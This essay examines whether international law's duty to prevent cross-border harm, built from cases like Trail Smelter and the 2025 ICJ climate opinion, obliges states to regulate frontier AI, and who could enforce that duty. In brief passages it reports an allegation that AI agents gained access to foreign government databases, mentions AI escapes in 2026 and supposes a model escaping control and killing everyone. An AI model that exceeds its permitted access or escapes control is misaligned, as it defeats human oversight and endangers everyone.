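The lead and zinc smelter at Trail, British Columbia, was about seven miles from the border, and its sulphur dioxide drifted down the Columbia River valley into Washington state. In 1935 Canada agreed to pay $350,000 for damage done before 1932, and the two governments asked a tribunal to decide what should happen next. According to InforMEA, the tribunal awarded the United States another $78,000 in 1938 for damage up to 1937.

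The tribunal's final decision in the *Trail smelter case* (1941), published by the United Nations, held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, if the case is serious and there is "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury. The tribunal also ordered lasting controls on the smelter, including automatic instruments to measure the gas, because the smelter had already caused damage and might cause more. The controls were meant to prevent future harm, but they still depended on harm having already occurred.

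The smelter tribunal had borrowed its standard of proof from an American case about a future danger. New York had asked the US Supreme Court to block New Jersey's plan to discharge sewage into New York Bay. The Court required clear and convincing evidence of a "threatened invasion of rights", and New York lost because equally reliable experts disagreed about whether the sewage would foul the water. The tribunal referred to an injury instead of a threat, which suited a dispute about damage that had already happened. But even the American standard would be hard to meet for an unprecedented danger, because experts nearly always disagree about such dangers.

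The tribunal also discussed a Swiss dispute over a shooting range in the canton of Aargau that endangered people in neighbouring Solothurn. A court stopped the shooting, then let it resume after Aargau had planned improvements, although some risk remained. Solothurn wanted all danger removed, but the court thought this "apparently goes too far", partly because the land was flat and only mountain valleys had perfectly safe ranges. The court could therefore act before anyone was hurt, but it did not require the risk to be eliminated.

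### A low probability of disaster

In 2001 the International Law Commission, a body of lawyers elected by the UN General Assembly to develop and codify international law, redefined the duty to prevent transboundary harm in terms of risk. Its *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* focus on the period before any harm occurs, because compensation often can't restore what people have lost.

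The Commission defined risk to include both a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm. It meant the definition to cover "ultrahazardous" activities, which rarely cause harm but cause grave harm when they do. Under the draft, a state must authorise a hazardous activity before it begins, assess the risk, and notify any other states the activity could affect. Those states have a right to help design the safeguards, but they can't veto the project.

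Some members wanted a list of hazardous activities, but the Commission decided against one, partly because new technology would soon make it out of date. It also thought that the danger usually depends on how and where people carry out an activity. Leaving out a list avoids the problem with fixed thresholds such as 10²⁶ computing operations, but makes it easier for a government to deny that the rules apply.

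The draft also covers only harm that an activity causes through its physical consequences, which could exclude some harm from software. The Institut de Droit International (2023) notes that the draft covers other states' ships and platforms on the open ocean but not harm to the ocean itself. Governments had not turned the articles into a treaty by July 2015, according to the United Nations' *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*. Customary law had already gone further in one respect, because the ICJ recognised in 1996 that states must also respect the environment of areas that no state controls.

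### A mill and a road

The ICJ made the duty more specific in 2010, when it decided a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over a pulp mill on the river between them. It held that a state must assess the environmental impact of a proposed industrial project if the project might do significant harm across a border. A state that skips the assessment has not shown due diligence, the standard for judging its efforts to prevent harm. The judges left each state to decide what the assessment should contain.

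The International Court of Justice found that Uruguay had broken a river treaty with Argentina by authorising a mill without first informing the two countries' joint commission. But it found no conclusive evidence that the mill had harmed the river, and it rejected Argentina's claim that Uruguay had broken its duty to prevent pollution.

A similar split appeared in 2015, in two cases between Costa Rica and Nicaragua that the ICJ decided together. The ICJ held that Costa Rica had breached its duty to assess the environmental impact before building a road close to the San Juan River, which belongs to Nicaragua. Nicaragua also complained that soil from the road was washing into the river, but it could not prove significant harm, so the ICJ found no breach of the substantive duty.

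Brunnée explains in *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* that these judgments worried international lawyers because they seemed to imply that a state could break the duty of prevention only by causing harm. If so, a government would have to study a danger in advance, but it could approve a project that its own study predicted would be catastrophic and not break the duty of prevention until the harm occurred.

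A possible narrower explanation of the 2015 judgment is that the judges answered only Nicaragua's accusation that Costa Rica had caused harm, and did not decide whether an unreasonable risk alone would have been enough.

### Plausible signs of danger

In 2011, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised governments on their duties when they sponsor companies that explore for or mine minerals on the deep seabed. Nobody was yet mining there commercially, so there was no record of accidents to study. The chamber nevertheless said that a state fails in its due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks".

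Plausible signs of danger are enough to oblige a government to investigate and take care. This is much less evidence than the smelter tribunal required, but another state that takes the government to court must still prove that it failed to meet this duty.

In a 2024 opinion on climate change and the oceans, the full tribunal added that whether a risk is significant depends on the probability and severity of the harm combined. It also said that a state with greater resources must do more. In 2025 the ICJ relied on both opinions.

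### The climate opinion, paragraph by paragraph

In March 2023, the General Assembly asked the ICJ what international law requires states to do about greenhouse gas emissions. The judges answered unanimously on 23 July 2025. Some states had argued that the duty of prevention covers only direct cross-border damage, like the smelter's. The judges rejected this argument in paragraph 134 of their opinion and applied the duty to the climate.

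Under paragraph 274, the duty exists where there is a risk of significant harm, even if no harm has yet been caused. Under paragraph 275, a state must take greater care as the harm becomes more probable or more serious. The text gives no formula for combining probability and seriousness, and it does not set a probability below which a state may ignore the risk.

In paragraphs 293 and 294, which deal with uncertainty, the judges drew on the mild form of the precautionary principle, which covers only cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They also adopted the seabed chamber's view that a state may not ignore plausible indications of risk. Under paragraph 283, governments must look for the information they need to judge a danger, so they can't escape responsibility by choosing not to find out.

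In paragraph 135 the judges described the duty to prevent harm as one of conduct, which requires a state to use all the means reasonably available to it. A state may therefore comply fully and still be the source of a disaster.

In paragraph 433, the judges said that a state is responsible for a wrongful act "whether the act causes harm or not". But a state that wants compensation must show that the wrongful act caused its loss. The judges added in paragraph 445 that, even if there has been no harm, a state must stop its wrongful conduct and not repeat it.

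### Whether the opinion settles the question

Brunnée thinks these paragraphs remove the doubt left by the two river disputes. On her reading, a state has always breached the duty by failing to take measures that match the risk, even if no harm follows. Another state needs to prove harm only if it wants compensation. She also thinks the judges meant to end the sharp separation between procedure and substance, since a government can hardly prevent a danger it has not assessed.

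Brunnée's reading of the opinion is probably the best one, but it is less secure than she suggests. Under paragraph 433, which covers state responsibility in general, an act can be wrongful without causing harm. The paragraph doesn't cover whether failing to prevent something is wrongful if it never happens, which depends on the particular duty. Brunnée supports her reading by joining words from paragraph 433 to a sentence in paragraph 427 about failing to protect the climate.

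Paragraph 274 gives her more support, but it concerns when the duty begins, which can be long before anyone breaches it. The ICJ made this distinction in 2007, in Bosnia's case against Serbia over the Srebrenica massacre. It held that a state must act to prevent genocide as soon as it learns, or should have learned, of a serious risk, but breaches this duty only if genocide takes place. In the climate opinion, the judges quoted what the 2007 judgment said about due diligence in the paragraph immediately before that ruling, but they didn't explain whether the ruling also applies to environmental harm.

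The strongest reply is in paragraph 444, where the judges included failing to regulate emissions with due diligence and failing to carry out an impact assessment among their examples of wrongful acts, without mentioning any resulting damage. There is also a good reason to treat the environment differently from genocide. The 2001 articles require states to reduce risk as well as prevent harm, and a government that approves a dangerous project without safeguards has already failed to reduce the risk.

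Other parts of the opinion suggest the opposite. In paragraph 429, the judges described the wrongful act as "actions or omissions causing significant harm to the climate system" in breach of a state's obligations. They may not have been considering failures that cause no harm, because they had already found in paragraph 278 that emissions were causing significant harm. That finding also meant they didn't need to decide what happens when there is a risk but no harm. A government accused of neglecting a purely future danger could therefore argue that their remarks about such cases were incidental.

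The opinion is also advisory and doesn't bind any state, but governments and courts treat advisory opinions as authoritative statements of the law, as they do ICJ judgments, which bind only the states in the case. A more serious limitation is that none of the decisions from Trail to the climate opinion found a breach of the substantive duty over a danger that had never materialised. The seabed chamber came closest to addressing this problem, but it was giving general advice rather than judging a particular state's conduct.

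### A laboratory with a small chance of disaster

Suppose a private laboratory alters viruses to study how they spread, and each year there is a one in 100,000 chance that a virus will escape and kill 800 million people worldwide. That is 8,000 expected deaths a year. A chemical plant with a one in ten chance each year of killing ten people across the border would cause one expected death a year. The Commission's definition of risk covers both, but a rule that applied only after harm occurred would usually cover only the plant.

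There is a 99.97 per cent chance that no virus escapes over 30 years. If a government breached international law only when harm occurred, one that ignored the danger would almost certainly not be in breach during that time. On Brunnée's reading, it would be in breach as soon as it failed to take measures that matched the risk.

The ICJ developed its version of the duty for the environment, but that is probably not a serious obstacle to applying it to a pandemic, which mainly hurts people. The 2001 articles also cover harm to people, and the ICJ repeated in its climate opinion that the environment includes the living space and health of human beings. A virus that crosses a border is also plainly a physical consequence of the laboratory's work.

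Foster divides due diligence into seven elements. To meet them, the government would need laws on such research, with inspectors and penalties, and would have to apply them to a private laboratory as strictly as to its own. It would have to assess the risk before the work began, follow the science, and take account of international standards for laboratory safety. It would also have to notify and consult other states if they could help work out the necessary precautions. Since the whole world is at risk, this could mean nearly every state.

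The remaining elements are precaution and the state's capabilities. Suppose some experts estimate the yearly chance of an escape at one in 100,000 and others at one in 10 million. Both groups agree that a better air-filtration system would halve the risk, at a cost of $20 million a year. At $10 million a life, the filters would prevent an expected loss of $40 billion a year on the higher estimate and $400 million on the lower one. A rich government should require them whichever group is right, so scientific uncertainty would be a poor excuse for waiting.

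It is much harder to say whether the government should close the laboratory. With the filters in place, the expected loss would still be $40 billion a year on the higher estimate and $400 million on the lower. If the research produced medical benefits worth $1 billion a year, closure would be right only on the higher estimate. The ICJ has not told states to make this calculation, and the precautionary principle provides no way to choose between the two estimates. The judges required a stringent standard for the climate partly because the danger was beyond dispute. They also wrote that the standard is more demanding where there is generally recognised evidence that harm is highly probable. For the laboratory, the possible number of deaths is a reason for a stricter standard, but the disagreement among experts may be a reason for a weaker one.

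The duty would be less demanding if the laboratory were in a poor country. The ICJ accepted that a state may not be at fault if it lacks the means to obtain and act on scientific information, but it ruled out a general exemption. This is fair to poor governments, but it gives the rest of the world less protection from a laboratory that may have worse equipment and fewer inspectors. The judges also called on states to share technical knowledge, which would help if richer countries paid for the laboratory's filters.

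Some precautions might carry risks of their own. For example, a government might want to release a weakened virus to make people immune. The ICJ expects states to use risky technologies with prudence and caution, and Foster, in *Science and the Precautionary Principle*, reads this as a warning against states acting alone. She suggests the warning could apply to attempts to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. It would also make sense for a weakened virus that could spread beyond the country that released it.

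Another state would also struggle to prove that the government had been careless, because the laboratory and its regulators would hold most of the evidence. Foster notes that the ICJ requires a state to show that its policies meet its customary duties if it stays outside the climate treaties and doesn't cooperate with their members in an equivalent way. She wonders whether this signals a wider reversal of the burden of proof. Such a reversal would greatly help a state concerned about a secretive laboratory, but the judges were writing about states outside a detailed set of climate treaties, and applying the idea to a field without such treaties would be a large step.

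Finally, suppose the government does everything that the seven elements require, and the risk falls to one in a million a year. Because the virus could kill a tenth of humanity, that still amounts to 800 expected deaths a year. If it escaped anyway, the government would probably not have broken its duty, because it would have used all the means reasonably available to it. Refusing a licence is arguably always one of those means, and one that a government must use when the remaining risk is too great. But the ICJ has never said how great that is, and the 2001 articles assume that a hazardous activity may go ahead with proper precautions. American regulators have a numerical goal for the risk of a large radioactive release, but the duty of prevention has no equivalent, even for a danger this great.

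## Whether the duty of prevention reaches AI

The duty of prevention fits an escaped virus fairly well. It fits AI less clearly, because an AI system is software and the harm people fear from it is mostly not pollution. No international court has decided whether a state must stop companies on its territory from building AI that could kill everyone. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that states already have a duty to regulate this danger. They rely more on the precautionary principle and the right to life than on the cases about smelters and rivers.

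Their argument has four main premises:

1. Precaution is a general principle of international law, so it applies even where no treaty covers the danger.
2. It protects human life and health as well as the environment.
3. It obliges governments to act, and does not merely permit them to.
4. The right to life obliges a state to protect people from grave threats, even uncertain ones that private companies create.

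AI might cause human extinction, and nobody knows how likely this is. Druzin and his co-authors conclude that states must regulate AI development, although they leave open what the regulation should be.

They compare AI with climate change in the early 1990s, when climate science was less certain. In 1991 Vanuatu's ambassador to the UN, Robert van Lierop, told climate negotiators that small island states could not wait for conclusive proof: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." His argument is a good reason to have a rule that applies before harm, but it doesn't show that governments have already accepted one for AI.

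### Precaution outside environmental law

The first premise has a lot of support in environmental law. Governments have written precaution into treaties on the ozone layer, the climate and biodiversity. In 2011 the seabed chamber saw a trend towards making it part of customary law, which falls short of finding that it already was. In 2006 a panel of the World Trade Organization (WTO), deciding a dispute over genetically modified crops, had noted that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general or customary principle. The ICJ relied on it in the 2025 climate opinion, but only to help define what states must do about an environmental danger.

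Druzin and colleagues argue that precaution applies beyond the environment, citing agreements on chemicals, biotechnology and food safety. They also point out that governments put human beings at the centre of the 1992 Rio Declaration, the source of the best-known version of the principle. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst argued in 2007 that precaution in general international law covers only the environment. His view seems stronger. Even if governments protected the environment for people's sake, it doesn't follow that they agreed to apply precaution to every threat to people.

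The WTO dealt with this question in *EC-Hormones*. The European Community had banned meat from cattle treated with growth hormones, and the United States and Canada challenged the ban. Europe argued that precaution was part of customary law and justified the ban. In 1998 the Appellate Body, the WTO's highest tribunal, declined to decide whether precaution had that status. It said the principle still lacked "authoritative formulation", at least outside environmental law. It also held that precaution could not override a trade agreement that required Europe to base the ban on a risk assessment. Europe lost, largely because its studies covered the hormones in general and not the residues left in meat.

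The Appellate Body left the question open, and its ruling is 28 years old. It also accepted that a responsible government may rely on a respected minority of scientists, and that governments tend to be cautious when the damage could be irreversible. A government that restricted an AI product on the advice of such a minority could cite the ruling in its defence.

That would help a government that wanted to act, but the third premise is about governments that don't want to. The late James Crawford, a judge at the ICJ, wrote that precaution can be understood as justifying regulation when the evidence is unclear. On that reading, a state may restrict dangerous AI but breaks no rule by leaving it unregulated. Another ICJ judge, Antônio Augusto Cançado Trindade, thought precaution could oblige a state to act. Druzin and his co-authors prefer this stronger reading and cite the seabed chamber, which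 treated precaution as part of due diligence. But the chamber was interpreting duties that states had accepted in a treaty on the sea, and no such treaty covers frontier AI.

Druzin and his co-authors would also like states to require AI developers to understand a product's dangers fully before selling it. There is a precedent in a 1992 treaty on the north-east Atlantic, which required states that wanted to keep the option of dumping certain radioactive waste at sea to report studies showing that the dumping would do no harm. But Druzin and his co-authors admit that a general reversal of the burden of proof does not have enough international support, and the ICJ refused to reverse it in the pulp mill case.

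### The dispute over cyberspace

A lawyer could also try to bring AI under existing law without relying on precaution. In *'Handle with Care'*, a chapter for a handbook on warfare and AI, Coco and Dias (2024) describe a "patchwork" of existing duties that require states to take care. They see due diligence as a standard for judging how well a state carries out these duties, which they argue apply to any technology.

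One of them comes from the *Corfu Channel* case. In 1946 two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. The ICJ held in 1949 that Albania must have known about the minefield and should have warned the ships. It stated that no state may knowingly let others use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. Coco and Dias read this rule to cover acts that a government should have known about, and acts by private groups. They apply it to foreign disinformation spread through social media recommendation algorithms.

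The principle might also apply to the incidents of 2026. California alleges that OpenAI's agents gained access to foreign government databases. If they did, the American government can hardly claim that another such intrusion was unforeseeable. The principle is harder to apply to a model that has done nothing yet, because a government would have to know, or have reason to know, what the model was going to do.

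States also disagree about whether a duty like this applies to computer networks. Coco and Dias note that Finland, France and the Netherlands have called due diligence in cyberspace both a principle and an obligation. In 2015, however, a group of government experts at the UN agreed only as a voluntary norm that states "should not" knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts online. Britain argued in 2021 that there was not yet enough state practice to establish a specific customary rule of due diligence in cyberspace, and Israel had taken a similar position the year before. Governments that take this view would probably object to extending the duty to cover AI agents that attack computers.

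Coco and Dias prefer to argue about what states must prevent rather than what to call the duty. This is sensible where a state already has a duty, such as the duty to protect its people's lives, but their patchwork of duties does not cover cases where it has none.

The International Law Commission may eventually clarify the matter. It added due diligence to its programme of work in 2025 and appointed Penelope Ridings, a New Zealand barrister, to lead the project. Her first report, which the Commission discussed in 2026, reviews material from the late nineteenth century to the present. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace*, published by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), notes that the report acknowledges that the law lacks clarity. In *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law* (2026), Commission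 member Oyarzábal called due diligence one of the most complex issues in contemporary international law.

Ridings raised the main question in a lecture announced by the LCIL International Law Centre Podcast. She asked whether the ICJ had opened the door to a general customary duty not to harm the rights and interests of other states, or had kept due diligence as a standard attached to particular duties. A general duty would cover AI without a new treaty, but otherwise lawyers must first find a duty for the standard to attach to. An article in Just Security, an American law and policy journal, claims only that international law "arguably" requires states to exercise care when they let companies develop and deploy AI agents on their territory.

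### The right to life

The right to life is the most promising of the particular duties. Almost every government accepts it, and it covers more than the environment. It could also apply even if the first two premises fail, because a state's duty to protect its people's lives doesn't depend on whether precaution is a general principle.

Human rights law binds states, not companies, so an AI developer does not breach it by building a dangerous model. But a government must protect people from private companies as well as from its own officials. This duty also covers threats that don't come from people. In 2008 the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for failing to protect the town of Tyrnauz from mudslides. Druzin and colleagues reason that a state would therefore have to protect people from an AI system that nobody controlled.

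Courts disagree about whether these duties extend to people abroad. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights advised in 2017 that a state can be responsible for serious environmental damage that activities on its territory cause in other countries. The European Court of Human Rights took a narrower view in April 2024, when it dismissed complaints over climate change by six young people in Portugal against 32 other countries because the applicants were outside those countries' jurisdiction. This disagreement matters less for extinction than for cross-border pollution. An AI system that killed everyone would also kill the people of the country that had let a company build it, so that country's duty to its own population would already cover the risk.

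Consent is a bigger obstacle. The United States ratified the main treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, in 1992. China signed it in 1998 but has never ratified it. Neither country is a party to the European or the American human rights convention, so the judgments of the courts that enforce those conventions do not bind the two countries where most frontier developers work. Druzin and his co-authors answer that the right to life is also customary law. This is probably true of the ban on arbitrary killing, but it is less clear that China, by accepting that ban, has accepted a duty to regulate a technology because of what it might do one day.

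### How foreseeable the threat must be

A government can't protect everyone from everything, so courts limit the duty to threats the authorities could have known about. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), a teacher obsessed with a pupil shot him and killed his father. The family had complained to the police about the teacher for months. The European Court held that the police must act if they know, or ought to know, of "a real and immediate risk" to the life of a particular person. It found that the family had not shown that the police knew or ought to have known of such a risk, so Britain had not violated the right to life.

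Human extinction would fail this test, because nobody can show that it is immediate. But the European Court applies a looser test to dangerous activities that threaten the public, and requires states to regulate their licensing, operation, security and supervision. In April 1993 methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people who lived beside it. Experts had warned two years earlier that an explosion could happen. The court held in 2004 that Turkey had violated the right to life, although nobody could have known in advance which residents would die or when.

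The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, goes further in General Comment 36, its 2019 guide to the right to life. It asks states to exercise due diligence against "reasonably foreseeable threats", and it accepts that a state can violate the right even if nobody dies. It also endorses a precautionary approach, but only when discussing the environment, climate change and unsustainable development. The Committee's comments carry weight with courts but do not bind governments.

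Druzin and his co-authors cite these decisions as signs that the right to life now covers grave but uncertain risks. The decisions support this less firmly than they suggest. The Istanbul judgment came after an explosion, and the Russian one after the mudslides. They also rely on *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), in which islanders in the Torres Strait complained that rising seas could make their homes uninhabitable within 10 to 15 years. The Committee did consider this future danger, but it found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islanders or move them. (It did find that Australia had violated their rights to home life and to their culture.)

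That reasoning makes sense for a rising sea, which people can measure every year. Applied to AI, it could mean that the danger is considered too distant to count until it is too late to stop. Yuval Shany, the General Comment's lead author, seems to have had a similar worry. He argued that states must deal with the causes of a threat, since otherwise they would act too late.

Governments would also struggle to argue that they have never heard of the danger. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged in the Bletchley Declaration that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. In September 2026 the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, told governments that advanced AI could pose an existential risk and called for international limits on what AI may do, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). A court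 could still decide that governments know too little about the risk to call it reasonably foreseeable.

### What could serve as scientific evidence

Druzin and his co-authors cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. In the hormones case, a scientist told the WTO that hormone-treated meat might cause a very small number of cancers. The Appellate Body did not think this was enough to justify the ban, because he had not studied the meat residues himself. A tribunal could object to the survey on similar grounds, since it records researchers' beliefs rather than findings about a particular system.

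The trade agreement on food and plant safety does not apply to AI, but one of its rules could be a useful model. When there is too little evidence for a proper risk assessment, the rule lets a government take provisional measures based on the information available. The government must then look for more evidence and review the measures within a reasonable time. A government could limit the training of more powerful models on the same terms. This would answer part of Wildavsky's complaint about caution, because the government could not keep the limit in place without investigating further.

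In climate cases, judges can rely on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose main conclusions governments approve line by line. The nearest equivalent for AI is the *International AI Safety Report*. More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, published its second edition in February 2026. The report is independent of AI companies and reviews the research on loss of control, among other dangers. But governments don't approve its findings one by one, and it reports that experts disagree about how likely a loss of control is. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI that might in time carry more authority with governments.

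A report that finds experts divided can still help establish a legal duty of prevention, because the seabed chamber required only plausible signs of danger. The tests and escapes of 2026 would probably meet that standard if it applied to AI. They are much weaker support for a legal duty to halt development, since a government could argue that better security would deal with everything that has gone wrong so far.

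### Two countries with opposite policies

Even if a state has a duty to prevent catastrophe, it may be hard to tell what the duty requires. One country might forbid companies to train any model more powerful than today's. Another might subsidise its own developers to build such a model quickly, because it thinks a less careful rival will otherwise get there first. Both could claim to be using all the means reasonably available to prevent a catastrophe. If both are right, the duty does not settle the most important choice, which is whether to build more powerful models.

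Lawyers face a version of this problem with solar radiation modification (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight). Sulyok's *Can International Law Limit Our Technological Imagination?* (2025) analyses competing interpretations of the duty of prevention for this technology. Someone could invoke the duty to oppose releasing particles into the air, because of the side effects, or to support it, because it might prevent warming.

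In *Due Diligence in International Law* (2023), the Swiss legal scholar Samantha Besson argues that judges can reach a definite answer about due diligence, even though the standard varies and each case needs fresh reasoning. On her account, a judge first asks what any reasonable state would do at a minimum, which includes having a government organised well enough to supervise dangerous activities. The judge then adjusts the standard to the circumstances, such as how much the state knew, what it could afford, how far it controlled the source of the danger, and how likely and severe the harm was.

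The minimum does rule out some policies. Coco and Dias propose impact assessments, testing, continued oversight, human involvement and regulation. A government that required none of these for frontier AI would struggle to claim it had taken reasonable care. In the example, the country that helps its developers build faster would at least have to test and monitor their models and make the companies obey safety rules.

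The United States would be a difficult case. In 2026 it had no mandatory national framework for AI companies, and its accord with six of them was voluntary. It could answer that the Commerce Department had forced two models offline in June and that a federal task force had ordered companies to report incidents. A judge could reasonably decide either that these actions were enough supervision or that they fell short of a proper system of regulation.

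Besson's reply also depends on judges doing the reasoning. She notes that due diligence has become important in fields where courts decide many cases, such as human rights and investment, and that its development needs more study in fields where international judges rarely rule. AI is one of the latter for now. Without a series of judgments, each government would decide for itself what was reasonable.

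Technical standards could fill some of the gap. In the pulp mill case, the ICJ compared the mill with a European guide to the best available techniques for making pulp and paper. A court could compare a country's AI rules with an international testing standard in the same way. Besson warns against relying too heavily on such standards, or on checklists of procedures. Standards and checklists make it easier to see whether a state has complied, but judges may then stop asking whether its conduct was reasonable. In AI, developers have much of the expertise, so a court that deferred to industry standards could let companies define the care that states must take in overseeing them.

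She is also wary of reducing the limits of due diligence to a cost-benefit calculation. She wants judges to weigh a state's reasons for what it did, in light of the equal standing of states and their peoples. This seems right when one country bears the burdens and another gets the benefits. But a judge could not use this approach to determine how small the chance of extinction must be before a government may allow a model, and the law sets no number for that, just as it sets none for the virus laboratory.

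### Countries without frontier developers

The United States and China, where most frontier developers work, together have about 1.75 billion people. If AI killed everyone, more than three-quarters of the dead would be in other countries. Nigeria, for example, has roughly 230 million people and no frontier developer. A 1 per cent chance of extinction would mean 2.3 million expected deaths there, but Nigeria's regulators could do almost nothing to reduce the risk.

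A duty of prevention would help such countries if it made the states that host developers take their safety into account. It could also harm them by slowing AI down. A country with few doctors might gain more from medical AI than a rich country would, and the governments that slowed AI down might not compensate it for the loss. The right to life supports this concern too. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, has encouraged governments to use AI to improve health and protect life. Governments and campaigners could therefore cite the right to life both for and against slowing AI down.

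Some governments may also suspect that safety is a pretext for keeping them dependent. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (ICT4Peace, 2026) describes "sovereign AI" as a defining trend of the mid-2020s, in which states are investing in their own computing infrastructure and models. Poorer states would have good reason to reject the duty of prevention if the existing AI powers invoked it to stop others from catching up while continuing to build more powerful systems themselves.

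Besson accepts a related criticism, that the idea of a "reasonable" state is mainly Western, and she wants judges to draw on other legal traditions so that the standard becomes more widely shared. She also defends the standard's flexibility, because a duty that depends on a state's means requires more of rich countries than of poor ones.

That flexibility could create a loophole. If poor countries had to meet a much lower standard, a developer could move its computers to one of them, as shipowners register vessels in countries with lax rules. In 2011, the seabed chamber held that developing countries that sponsor mining generally have the same duties as rich ones, because otherwise companies might look for "sponsoring States of convenience". But it allowed the precautions to vary with a country's capabilities. Under the same approach to frontier AI, a poor country could ask richer ones for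 inspectors and technical help, but could not host a dangerous training run without supervising it.

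## Who could enforce a duty before harm, and by what means

If the duty of prevention covers AI, a government that lets a company train a dangerous model without supervision may already be breaking international law. No international prosecutor can charge it, so another government would have to complain. Suppose Nigeria believes the United States is letting a company train a model that could escape control and kill everyone. Nobody has been hurt yet, and the training will finish in six months.

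### Who may complain

States usually complain about wrongs done to themselves, but a state owes some duties, called obligations *erga omnes*, to all other states. Any state may object to a breach of these duties, even if it has suffered no injury. In its climate opinion for the UN General Assembly, the ICJ included among them the duty to prevent significant cross-border harm from greenhouse gases (paragraph 440), reasoning that all states share an interest in the atmosphere and the high seas. Any state may therefore hold another responsible for breaking that duty (paragraph 442).

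This rule was already in Article 48 of the International Law Commission's *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). Foster (2025) writes in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States* that scholars regard the opinion as the first time the ICJ itself accepted the rule.

An AI model is not part of the atmosphere, so Nigeria could not rely on paragraph 440 alone. It could argue that states have at least as strong a common interest in human survival as in protecting the atmosphere. It might not need this argument, because Nigerians would be among the dead. The United States would then owe the duty to Nigeria directly, as Canada owed it to the United States over the smelter at Trail.

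The remedies Nigeria could seek depend on whether it has been injured. Under paragraph 443, an uninjured state may demand that the other state stop the breach, promise not to repeat it, and compensate any victims. It can't claim compensation for itself. Compensation requires proof of damage, but the order Nigeria most wants doesn't depend on harm.

The International Law Commission (2007) explains in its commentary that a state must end any continuing breach, including a failure to act, as long as the rule it is breaking is in force. This obligation has no proportionality limit, unlike the obligation to restore what a breach has destroyed. The United States therefore couldn't argue that the burden of ending the breach would outweigh the benefit.

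The United States could still dispute what had to end. In the climate opinion, the judges wrote that the wrongful act is a state's breach of its obligations, not the emissions themselves. By the same reasoning, the wrong here would be the failure to supervise the company, and the United States might remedy it by sending inspectors while letting the training continue. To stop the training, Nigeria would have to persuade the judges that no reasonable state would allow it.

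Nigeria would also need evidence, most of which the company would hold. In the *Corfu Channel* case, the ICJ let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence because Albania controlled the waters where the mines lay, but required the inferences to leave no room for reasonable doubt. Any published risk assessments and incident reports would help Nigeria.

### No court without consent

Even with a strong case, Nigeria would probably have nowhere to take it. The ICJ can decide a dispute only if both governments have agreed to its jurisdiction, whether for that case, in a treaty, or in a general declaration. Roughly 75 countries, including Nigeria, have made such a declaration. China has not, and the United States withdrew its declaration in the 1980s after Nicaragua sued it. Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, still has one, but its declaration excludes disputes with Commonwealth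 countries such as Nigeria.

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) held in 1995, in a case about East Timor, that its jurisdiction depends on states' consent even when the duty at issue is owed to everyone. The Gambia could sue Myanmar in 2019 over its treatment of the Rohingya, although no Gambians were among the victims, because both countries had joined the Genocide Convention and accepted its clause giving the ICJ jurisdiction. No comparable treaty covers frontier AI.

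The Marshall Islands, where the United States repeatedly tested nuclear weapons between 1946 and 1958, ran into this problem. In April 2014 it brought claims against all nine countries that it said possessed such weapons, accusing them of failing to negotiate disarmament. Its legal basis was firmer than any that exists for AI, because the International Court of Justice had unanimously advised in 1996 that states must pursue such negotiations in good faith and bring them to a conclusion.

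According to the International Court of Justice's *Nuclear Arms and Disarmament (Judgment)* (2016), the Marshall Islands invited six of the nine nuclear-armed states, including the United States, China and Russia, to accept jurisdiction for the case. None did, so only the claims against Britain, India and Pakistan went ahead. The ILA Reporter's *Nuclear Disarmament Reappears at the International Court of Justice* (2017) notes that the Marshall Islands wanted an order giving these countries one year to comply.

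On 5 October 2016 the judges dismissed all three cases because they found no legal dispute between the parties, so they never decided whether anyone had broken the duty. A dispute requires two states to hold clearly opposite views about an obligation. The judges held that the case against Britain could go ahead only if, before the case began, Britain had known, or could not have been unaware, that the Marshall Islands opposed its position.

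The Marshall Islands relied partly on two speeches. In September 2013, its foreign minister urged all nuclear powers to intensify their efforts, which the judges did not consider an accusation. In February 2014, at a conference in Mexico, the country said that states with nuclear weapons were failing to meet their legal obligations. But Britain wasn't there, and the speech didn't specify what Britain had done wrong.

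The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the president's casting vote decided it, according to the International Court of Justice's summary of the judgment, *Obligations concerning Negotiations relating to Cessation of the Nuclear Arms Race* (2016). Vice-President Yusuf objected that his colleagues had introduced a new test of awareness. Alvarez-Jimenez, in *A Recent Nuclear Weapons Fiasco by the International Court of Justice*, accused them of bowing to the nuclear powers and compared the judgment with the court's 1974 decision to end New Zealand's case over French nuclear tests without ruling on whether the tests were lawful.

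Nigeria could avoid this failure with a letter that named the United States, described the breach and asked for a reply. But a government that expects a lawsuit can change the terms of its consent. In February 2017 Britain began requiring six months' notice of any claim. It also excluded cases about nuclear weapons unless the other four nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty joined the proceedings. A country with AI developers could write a similar exception for AI. In this example, six months' notice would also give the training time to finish.

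Britain also objected in 2016 that other nuclear powers were absent from the case. A country in an AI race could say the same about its rivals. The climate opinion weakens this defence, because the judges said a state may hold one country responsible without pursuing every country that contributed to the damage. Still, the ICJ won't decide a case if it would first have to rule on the conduct of a state that hasn't consented to its jurisdiction.

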